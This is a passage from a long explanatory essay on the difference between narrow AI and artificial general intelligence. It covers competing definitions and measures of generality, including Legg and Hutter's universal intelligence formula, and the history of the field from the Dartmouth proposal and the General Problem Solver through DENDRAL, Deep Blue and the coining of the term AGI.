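# Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence: the distinction, the core AGI hypothesis and their critics

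## What narrow AI and artificial general intelligence mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long distinguished narrow AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI can do only a particular set of tasks, and people have to rework it when the task or its context changes. AGI is AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not anticipate. The usual example comes from chess, where IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue could not play checkers, a simpler game on the same board, unless its engineers rebuilt it, whereas a person who knows neither game can learn both.

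In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) compare the chess computer Deep Blue to animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does, whereas a human who watches them can learn to do both. Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim that human intelligence applies far more generally than that of other species, but not that it is fully general, since people are plainly better at some kinds of thinking than at others. On this view, generality is a matter of degree, although dividing AI into narrow and general makes it sound like a yes-or-no property.

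### The definitions

The field has never agreed on an exact definition of AGI. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who popularized the term, does not think this matters much in practice, since biologists study viruses without a crisp definition of life. Instead of a definition, *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) gives several characteristics of general intelligence. A general intelligence does not depend on a highly specific set of tasks, applies what it has learned to contexts very different from those it has met before, and interprets the task at hand flexibly, in light of the wider world. A narrow system lacks these characteristics. Goertzel adds that, in practice, when the context or specification changes slightly, someone usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did.

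*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines narrowness by how much of the adapting is done by engineers rather than by the system itself. A system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. This definition has the advantage that interventions can be counted. But it also implies that a program that did one job and adjusted itself to every change in that job would be less narrow than a program that did a thousand jobs with constant human tuning. Most people would hesitate to call the one-job program more general.

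An early definition required more than any of this. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the first book with AGI as its title, Pennachin and Goertzel defined AGI as a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Goertzel's 2023 list has no such requirement.

### Scope, generalization and performance level

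The contrast between narrow and general AI conflates properties that can vary separately. Scope is the range of tasks and environments in which a system performs competently. Performance level is how well it does a given task. Generalization is applying what a system learned in some situations to succeed in different ones.

The best-known attempt to separate scope from performance is the "Levels of AGI" framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. The framework, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), defines performance as the depth of a system's capabilities, measured against people on a given task, and generality as their breadth, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen threshold. By these definitions, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is very deep but very narrow. The framework has several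 levels of depth but only two of breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a graded dimension, separate from autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale has five levels, and the top one requires the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

Neither scale measures generalization directly. For that the standard reference is Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines generalization informally as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguishes several degrees:

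- A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation does not generalize at all, since the game holds no uncertainty for the program or its author.
- Local generalization copes with new examples of a familiar task. An image classifier that has trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort photographs it has never processed.
- Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers could not have foreseen. A household robot that could enter a strange kitchen and make coffee would have it.
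- Extreme generalization reaches entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly some other species.

Chollet adds that a strict test of generalization in a machine should use situations new to both the system and its developer. If the developer already knows a situation, they may have built the answer into the system.

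The table shows how far these properties can diverge, using scores for three imaginary systems on five tasks. A score of 100 matches the best human expert.

| Imaginary system | Chess | Translation | Reading X-rays | Tax returns | Trip planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All-rounder | 45 | 45 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Uneven system | 130 | 140 | 120 | 5 | 5 |

Performance level is the weakest criterion for deciding which of these systems is general, because a pocket calculator multiplies better than any human being and nobody considers it general. On performance, the specialist has the highest single score, and the uneven system has the highest average (80, against 45 for the all-rounder and 30 for the specialist).

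Scope looks like the natural reading, and it favors the all-rounder if the pass mark is low. With a pass mark of 40, the all-rounder passes five tasks, the uneven system three and the specialist one. At 60, the all-rounder passes none and the uneven system becomes the broadest of the three, although no system has changed. Any measure of scope depends on a performance threshold and a set of tasks, and someone has to choose both. If two more kinds of medical scan replaced tax returns and trip planning, the uneven system might well be superhuman on all five tasks. The "Levels of AGI" paper did not specify which tasks to use or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same objection to every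 definition of AGI based on performance. A result is only as general as the set of tasks tested, and that set is often chosen by the party claiming to have AGI.

The table contains no information about generalization. Suppose the all-rounder consists of five modules, each of which its engineers tuned by hand. It would score zero on a sixth task until they wrote a sixth module. Suppose also that the specialist learned chess from a rulebook and some practice, and could learn checkers and then tax returns the same way. Its row has four zeros because nobody has yet given it anything else to learn. The specialist would then be the more general system on Chollet's account.

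People rarely have to make these distinctions about one another because, as Chollet explains, a person's skill at a game like chess is fair evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with an ability general enough to learn many other skills. The inference fails for a program because its developers can supply the skill directly or produce it with enough training data, in which case the program's victories show the developers' intelligence.

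### The g factor

Psychologists have measured how strongly different abilities are correlated in people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated to it. The g factor summarizes this tendency statistically, as a single number per person that captures as much as possible of what scores on different mental tests have in common. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists have long disagreed about what causes the pattern. Spearman suspected a kind of mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson replied that the correlations would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests happened to overlap in the ones they used. Others doubt that the tests measure anything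 so fixed. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that they are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions.

The term "AGI" deliberately resembles psychology's "general intelligence", and Goertzel counts this among its original attractions. The resemblance can mislead, though, because general intelligence in the psychological sense concerns correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities, as Krakauer stresses. A single system also cannot have a g factor by itself, so no row of the table above contains one. To find one, a researcher would need to compare many systems and see whether those with high scores in one column tend to have high scores in the rest.

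Researchers have now done this with large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Krakauer took 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks and found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation, well above the human figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. These results are weaker evidence of AGI than they look. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which by itself produces correlations. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell from 90 percent to 77. The models also learn from overlapping data, and their makers aim at the same well-known tests. The common factor may also have weakened once companies began to release models specialized for reasoning. On four benchmarks, it fell from 92 percent for models of 2023 and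 early 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 on, but the later group has only four models, too few to settle the question. Even if the common factor is strong, every model in the sample could still fail at abilities the benchmarks don't test.

### Strong AI and human-level AI

"Strong AI" is often used to mean AGI, but the philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term, did not use it to describe the range of tasks a system can do. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) contrasts two claims. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and its programs simulate thinking. According to strong AI, a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things.

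Searle attacked the strong claim with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. He knows no Chinese, and he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers they can't distinguish from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program does what he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

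Whether a system is general and whether it has a mind are different questions. Searle's target was a very narrow program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burned hamburger. Searle took its admirers to be making the strong claim that it literally understood the stories. Conversely, if Searle is right, a machine could do everything people can do without understanding any of it.

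The confusion persists because the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what others now call AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls avoiding "strong AI" partly because Searle had already used it, and partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of Deep Blue, which played chess very well.

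"Human-level AI" is AI that matches people across the tasks people do. Many writers use it as a synonym for AGI, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) still makes the comparison, setting out a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. But the two ideas differ. A system might generalize widely and still be worse than people at most things. And a system that matched people at everything would be more than human-level, since computers already outdo everyone at arithmetic and would keep that advantage. Goertzel therefore prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as good as people in each major respect and possibly far better in some. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also points out that "the level of a human" is not a definite point, because there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities, and no fixed allowance of time or other resources.

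### Systems, research programmes and goals

The labels can describe systems. Deep Blue is narrow, and a machine that could learn nearly anything would be general. They can also describe research. Wang and Goertzel define AGI as AI research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, able to extend to fundamentally new areas. People were already doing AGI in this sense when they wrote, whether or not anyone had built a general system. AGI can also be a goal. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a community that had returned to the field's original ambition of building machines with general intelligence comparable to that of humans.

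The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, was general in its name and aim but narrow in what it could do. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could handle them. As Pennachin and Goertzel describe it, it solved puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing. Conversely, Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who regarded the label "AGI" as a slight on everyone outside the AGI camp, told Scientific American that supposedly narrow projects such as game-playing later helped advance machine intelligence.

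An argument about AGI as a kind of machine may therefore not apply to AGI as a research programme. A proof that no system can be completely general would not show that research on broad competence is a mistake. If narrow research someday produced a general system, AGI would exist, but the case for a separate research programme to reach it would be weaker. The core AGI hypothesis, which Goertzel stated in 2014, is about both research and machines. It claims that creating and studying broad, strongly generalizing systems differs in kind from creating and studying narrow ones.

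## 1955 to 2006: how general and narrow AI became separate names

In its first decades, the field did not need a separate name for general AI, because its founders used "artificial intelligence" to mean general intelligence. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, coined the phrase in a funding proposal dated August 31, 1955, which he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted ten people to spend the following summer working on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that they neither defined intelligence nor argued that a machine could have it. They listed problems to work on, including using language, forming concepts and abstractions, self-improvement and creativity. They wrote that computers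 might be too slow and too small, but that the main obstacle was not knowing how to write the programs.

The founders expected to start small. Alan Turing had already reasoned in 1948 that, given the poor sensors and motors of the day, the best starting points were games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics. Researchers later spent decades on "blocks worlds", simulated tabletops where a program had only to stack and describe toy blocks. According to Brooks, they used toy blocks as a way to make progress, with the tools they had, on problems that would matter for human-level intelligence.

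### The General Problem Solver

The one concrete achievement of the Dartmouth summer, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that could construct mathematical proofs. In 1957 the same three proposed the General Problem Solver (GPS), an attempt at a program that was not tied to any one subject. Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*.

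GPS used a method called means-ends analysis. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists what the method requires: a set of states, including a start and a goal; operators that turn one state into another; a procedure for finding the differences between two states; and a table that connects each kind of difference with operators that might reduce it. The program compares its current state with the goal, picks a difference, looks up a suitable operator and tries to apply it. If the operator can't be applied yet, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the procedure for that goal.

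The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how the method works. Three disks are stacked on the left-hand peg of three, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the right-hand peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the large disk is on the wrong peg, and the operator for that is to move it. Two disks are in the way, so the program sets the subgoal of getting them onto the middle peg. The medium disk is stuck under the small one, so the program sets a further subgoal of moving the small disk aside, which it can do at once. The small disk goes to the right-hand peg, the medium disk to the middle, and the small disk on top of the medium one. Now the large disk can move to the right-hand peg. The next difference is that the medium disk is on the wrong peg. The program deals with this the same way and finishes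 in seven moves.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to disks. Given logical formulas as the states and rules of inference as the operators, the same procedure will search for proofs. GPS was general in this sense, and McCarthy (1986), in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, credits it as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular subject. But a person still had to supply the states, the operators and the table of differences for every new subject, which for many problems is most of the work.

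McCarthy gives two reasons GPS failed as a general problem solver. First, the program treated every problem as one of transforming one expression into another by permitted rules, but problems in general do not have that form. Second, most of the knowledge people use to reach their goals is hard to write down as rules of this kind. Someone who wants to end a quarrel with a neighbor has a goal, but no list of legal moves and no table showing which move reduces which difference. Newell and his colleagues had suggested that improving GPS could itself be a problem for GPS to solve. McCarthy remarks that if the program had been really general, Newell and Simon's predictions of rapid success for AI might have come true.

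According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell*, Newell spent the rest of his career trying to overcome the inflexibility of these early programs and reach a general theory of the mind. He spent his last decade on Soar, a system he and his colleagues built for that purpose.

### The turn to specialists

In 1970, according to Scientific American, Minsky was still predicting that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. By then, a Stanford project called DENDRAL had produced strong evidence for building specialized programs instead. DENDRAL was designed to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and records how much there is of each weight.

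In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971) distinguish a problem solver's generality, the range of problems it is prepared to work on, from its expertness, the quality of its answers and the resources needed to produce them. These are close to what the previous section called scope and performance level. They argue that generality and expertness trade off, and quote Feigenbaum's earlier suggestion of a "kind of 'law of nature'" by which breadth and power are inversely related. Newell had said much the same in 1969, reasoning that every extra condition in the statement of a problem gives a method more to exploit, so a method that must work without those conditions is weaker.

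DENDRAL's first design was as general as possible within chemistry. Its Structure Generator could list every chemically plausible arrangement of a given set of atoms. Its Predictor worked out what spectrum each candidate should produce, and the program ranked the candidates by how well the predictions fitted the data. This worked for small molecules such as the amino acid glycine, which has 38 possible structures, 12 of them chemically plausible. The program ranked the right one first. Leucine, which is not a large molecule, has about 10,000 possible structures, 3,275 of them plausible. Using a crude theory of how molecules break up, the program cut these to 288 and ranked the right one tied for second. The generator produced too many candidates, and the Predictor took too long to test them.

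The obvious remedy, using the Predictor's better theory earlier to check each partly built molecule and drop the hopeless ones, failed because each check took a lot of computation and there were too many of them. The theory was also strongest on what happens at the ends of a molecule, but the generator built its candidates from the center outward, so the checks were most useful when it was too late to save much effort. Highly specialized rules taken from chemists did work. They used particular features of a spectrum to rule out whole families of structures before the search began. For organic amines, Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialized methods were up to thirty thousand times faster than the program's most general ones.

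The resulting program matched the best human chemists on a few families of molecules but performed at a novice's level or worse in most of chemistry. It became a model for expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one field, usually as a long list of if-then rules. In his catalogue note at Stanford, Feigenbaum identifies the 1971 paper as the first to publish the generalization that "knowledge is power".

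DENDRAL's makers were still pursuing generality in AI. They complained in 1971 that the program's success as an application had obscured their more general concerns, and they closed with a design for a general problem solver, a variant of what they called the "big switch" theory. Roughly, the theory is that a general system is a large collection of specialists plus something that chooses among them. They also thought that the hard problem might be acquiring specialist rules rather than tuning them. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, say that the project sought generality by automating the acquisition of knowledge.

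Still, most of the systems that followed were specialized and never became general. McCarthy's example is MYCIN, a medical program with many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill. It could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body, or represent anything that happens over time. Systems of this type also could not work out why canning preserves food. A person can easily reason that heat kills bacteria, so heating a sealed can kills any bacteria in it. But these programs could apply a rule only to particular, named bacteria, and nobody can name every bacterium in a can.

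McCarthy chose generality as the subject of his 1971 lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, but could not put his thoughts into satisfactory written form. When he published on it in 1986, he called the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He listed two symptoms. First, a small addition to the idea behind a program often means rewriting the program from the beginning, which is very nearly what people now mean by narrow AI. Second, nobody knew how to build a general store of common-sense knowledge that any program could draw on. He proposed stating facts in logic, independently of their use. The fact that colliding objects make a noise, for example, can help a program to make a noise, avoid one, or explain one. But each general fact seemed to need endless exceptions. The rule that birds can fly, for instance, fails for penguins, dead birds, and birds with their feet set in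 concrete.

Meanwhile the field was dividing into specialties. Planning, computer vision, speech and language, robotics and many others developed their own methods, and groups working on the same problems often broke away to found journals and conferences whose reviewers knew the background. Brooks, who took part in two such departures, says this is how research on a hard problem normally proceeds.

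### Deep Blue and the lesson of simple methods

On May 11, 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won the last game of its match against Kasparov. Its programmers had given it a guide to opening moves and a scheme for rating moves, based on the chess knowledge of grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Otherwise, the machine relied on speed. Distillations reports that it could analyze 200 million possible moves a second, and calls the method brute force, a kind of souped-up trial and error.

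In the first game, Deep Blue sacrificed a piece for a short-term advantage. Kasparov, the world champion, thought only a person would play so desperately, and he suspected that someone had intervened. Long afterwards Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, explained that the move came from a software glitch. The program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard had picked one at random.

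Researchers had known for decades that quite simple algorithms could often do tasks that seem to take general intelligence when people do them, and chess was the most famous case. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), Ben Goertzel calls this a "nontrivial discovery" of the 1960s and 1970s. He recalls being impressed as a teenager that a program on a very limited computer could beat him at checkers.

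This discovery has two possible interpretations, which lead to different research. One is that chess never required general intelligence. People use general intelligence to play it because that is what they have, so building a chess program teaches researchers little about how to build a general intelligence. The other, which Goertzel says he could understand, is that human intelligence may be an assortment of narrow tricks for tasks that mattered in evolution. If so, each new trick is a piece of the whole, and researchers who work on narrow problems are making progress toward general intelligence whether or not they think about it. Deep Blue could not settle the question, because it showed only that one trick was enough for one task, which both interpretations predict.

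In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the entrepreneur Peter Voss (2002) argues that the machine would not have become chess champion, other things being equal, if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. DENDRAL involved the same trade-off. Voss accepts that flexibility makes a system much less efficient, but thinks it is worthwhile because a general system could go on to learn any specialty, while a specialized one could not learn to be general.

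### Where the words came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He warned that new technologies could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Most of the paper concerns tiny machines that could copy themselves and manufacture weapons, but Gubrud also discussed AI because it could run the mines, factories and armies without people.

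Gubrud defines advanced artificial general intelligence as a system at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that can learn general knowledge, reason with it, and stand in for a person's mind at almost any point in industry or war. Such systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace people in jobs that range from organizing a mine to planning a battle. The definition suits his purpose, since an arms race depends on what machines can do rather than how they do it. But he did not set out to name a field. Elsewhere in the paper he uses "advanced artificial intelligence" and "human-equivalent AI" for much the same thing, and the AI researchers who later adopted "artificial general intelligence" did not get the term from him.

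"Narrow AI" has a different origin. By 2002 Kurzweil was pairing it with "strong AI". Unlike "weak", "narrow" describes a program's range rather than how well it works. A narrow program can perform very well, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess in 1997.

The modern use of "AGI" began with the search for a book title. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, which they had provisionally called "Real AI". Goertzel knew that this would be too controversial because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. In about 2002 he emailed friends for better ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later cofounded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Voss's chapter for the book, which appeared online on August 22, 2002, uses "AGI" throughout but gives the title of the forthcoming volume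 as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. So the term was in use among the contributors, and already in the subtitle, before it replaced "Real AI" as the main title.

Goertzel and Pennachin did not use Kurzweil's term "strong AI" in their book. Goertzel found its counterpart, "weak AI", insulting, and Searle had used "strong AI" to write about minds, while the book was about breadth of ability.

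Goertzel was not especially fond of "artificial general intelligence" either, and has doubts about all three words:

- "Artificial" suggests an artifice or a tool, and Goertzel did not think of general intelligences as only tools for people to use.
- "General" promises too much, because every real system will have limits and will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He kept the word because some systems can still be more general than others.
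- "Intelligence" has no clear meaning outside some very abstract mathematics. Legg had helped to collect more than 70 definitions of it.

Goertzel had these serious doubts even though he did the most to spread the term, and critics later developed the second and third into full objections. He defended the name on practical grounds. He argued that it connected with "AI", which everyone knew, and with the g factor in psychology, and that nobody had proposed anything better.

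Accounts differ on when the book came out. Goertzel gives 2005. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates Goertzel's popularizing of the term to 2007, which is also the year usually given in citations of the book. Pei Wang, who worked closely with Goertzel, says in his online introduction to the field that the editors began compiling the book in 2001 and published it in 2006. Wang's date is probably the best. Publishers often put the coming year on a book that appears late in the year, which would explain the 2007 date. Goertzel's date comes from an August 2011 blog post that is also unreliable about the second AGI conference. The post puts it in 2010, but Wang and Brooks both date the first of these annual conferences to 2008, so the second would have been in 2009.

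### The AGI community and its reception

About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006. The conferences began in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and the group also set up a society. Wang explains that many of these people used "AGI" to mean what "AI" had originally meant. They added the "G" to distinguish their work from the problem-specific research that they thought had taken over the old name.

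The new name therefore implied that the field had dropped its founding goal and that this group had picked it up again. The word "general" was also loose enough to cover people who agreed on little else. According to Wang, the participants had no common definition of AGI and no common plan for reaching it. Some wanted to imitate the structure of the brain, some wanted to reproduce a set of mental functions such as memory and planning, and others were looking for a single principle of rationality. Wang thinks the best way to pursue one of these aims is usually a poor way to pursue another. But the participants all believed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole that applies across many situations.

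They were less isolated than this suggests. Wang also records that several well-known AI researchers called for a return to the original goal between about 2004 and 2007, a period that included the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth summer. Minsky published a book on common sense and the human mind in 2006. "Human-level AI" became a less embarrassing topic but remained unpopular.

Mainstream researchers mostly did not accept that a separate field was needed. In the introduction to the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered eight common doubts, including that AGI is impossible, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, that special-purpose systems work better, that it is too early to try, and that existing AI research already includes AGI. Some of these doubts conflict, since existing research could not include AGI if AGI were impossible. But a newcomer could meet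 all of them at once, and the term remained somewhat disreputable for years. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, told a conference in San Francisco that he would talk about approaches to building AGI, but he hesitated before saying "AGI". The journalist who described the scene, in a profile that SPE reposted, thought Hassabis seemed to have just realized he was stating his ambition out loud.

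The longest-standing objection is that everyone in AI was already working on general intelligence. Voss had heard it often by 2002. Brooks still held it in 2018, when he wrote that thousands of researchers had been pursuing human-level intelligence for 62 years, and that the press had mistaken one small breakaway group for a sudden new push. He found little in common among the people who used the AGI label, and no engineering that might lead to a general system. He noted that the AGI journal had published 47 papers in about ten years, while a single computer vision journal, which he cofounded in 1987, had published 2,080. These figures are good evidence that the AGI community was small, but much weaker evidence about whether it was right, since a neglected problem would also have few papers.

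Brooks has a good case about researchers' goals. Newell spent his career on generality, McCarthy chose it for his Turing lecture, and even the makers of DENDRAL hoped to reach it through specialist programs. That goal is harder to see in what most researchers built from the 1970s on, and Brooks himself grants that their results were often narrow, and very narrow in practical applications. So "abandoned" is too strong a word. The field kept the goal but worked mainly on other things, partly because specialist programs gave better results.

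In reply to the objection, Voss granted that conventional, domain-specific research would eventually converge with AGI, but he expected the route to be long and inefficient unless someone deliberately worked out what general intelligence is and what it requires. He also thought that much of the work then being done on large knowledge databases and hand-coded skills would be wasted, because a system that could learn would acquire most of that knowledge and skill by itself. He was more optimistic than most about hardware, and believed that the computers of 2002 were already good enough for AGI if the design was right.

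## 2007 to 2014: definitions of general intelligence and the core AGI hypothesis

The AGI community had a name and an annual conference before it had an agreed definition of general intelligence. Researchers trying to build a general intelligence, or to judge whether someone else has built one, need an exact definition. Goertzel and Wang each offered one, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered another together.

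Goertzel defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he calls something complex if it has a rich variety of patterns. Keeping a room at 20 degrees is a simple goal in a simple environment, while running a hospital is a complex goal in a complex environment. Chess is also full of patterns, so a program that wins at chess and does nothing else achieves a fairly complex goal in a fairly complex environment. The definition doesn't specify how many different goals a system must be able to achieve.

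Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", a position he had argued in various forms since 1994. Under this definition, the system has limited memory and speed, can't control when a new goal arrives or how soon the answer is due, and may have no ready method for reaching that goal. Ordinary software rarely faces all of these conditions by itself. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, gives the example of a full disk, where the user, not the computer, decides what to delete to make room for a new file.

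On this account, a problem stops requiring intelligence once programmers have an algorithm for it and a machine fast enough to run it. Wang thinks it is fair that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works, though AI researchers often complain about this. A more awkward consequence is that a system could count as intelligent because it adapts as well as its resources allow, yet accomplish very little. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition, which would be closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

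### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because it only compares a person with other people. They distilled experts' informal definitions into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed it mathematically.

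In their framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Nearly any task fits this form. In one of their examples, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a player who can learn will eventually change the guess.

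The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The goal is implicit in the rewards.
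- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself.
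- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights are the most debatable part. There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all equal weight. They favored simple ones on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 and expect the answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. People answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason this way to do well on their measure on average.

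Suppose there were only three environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scored 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two would total 0.5. An all-rounder that scored 0.5 in each would total 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375. The specialist scores higher despite failing completely in two of the three environments. The measure adds up success and gives the most weight to simple environments, so it does not reward breadth as such.

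This complicates what Legg and Hutter write about Deep Blue. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter reasonably conclude that Deep Blue is too narrow and inflexible to score well. But its score is also low because chess takes a lot of bits to describe. Equally narrow machines can score well or badly depending on which task they know. The specialist in the example would have scored 0.125 if it had mastered the third environment instead of the first.

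An agent does need breadth to score near the top of the scale. In the example, the highest possible total is 0.875, and an agent that fails the third environment entirely can score at most 0.75, so any higher score requires some success in all three. Legg and Hutter similarly say that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. The measure therefore describes extreme generality well but is less reliable for comparing two mediocre systems, which is the comparison researchers usually have to make.

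The weights also depend on the reference computer. A description that is short in one programming language may be longer in another, and although the difference has a fixed limit, it can still change a ranking. If a different computer gave the three environments weights of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the specialist would drop to 0.125 and the all-rounder would stay at 0.4375. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference computer is simple.

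Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. This did not much trouble Legg and Hutter, who had set out to define intelligence and thought that finding good tests for it was a separate task. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It welcomes the effort to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting the environments this way.

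The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design Hutter had published earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward. It is impossible to build. At every step, a cut-down version called AIXItl searches all programs up to a certain length and running time, but there are about 10^30 programs of just 100 bits, and Goertzel calls this version completely infeasible too. The designs are still informative because they are so simple. Goertzel notes that, with near-infinite computing power, a very short program would be nearly as intelligent as possible. If that is right, general intelligence is difficult because resources are limited, a constraint that Wang had included in his definition and Legg and Hutter had left out of theirs.

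Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. They considered such limits "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition, and listed Wang's among the wrong ones. If a rat had human-level abilities, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence relative to brain size, which Wang's definition does not do. His definition requires a system to cope when resources run short, and this requirement would apply equally to the rat and the person. Wang replied that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system does not necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow.

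### Separating breadth from degree

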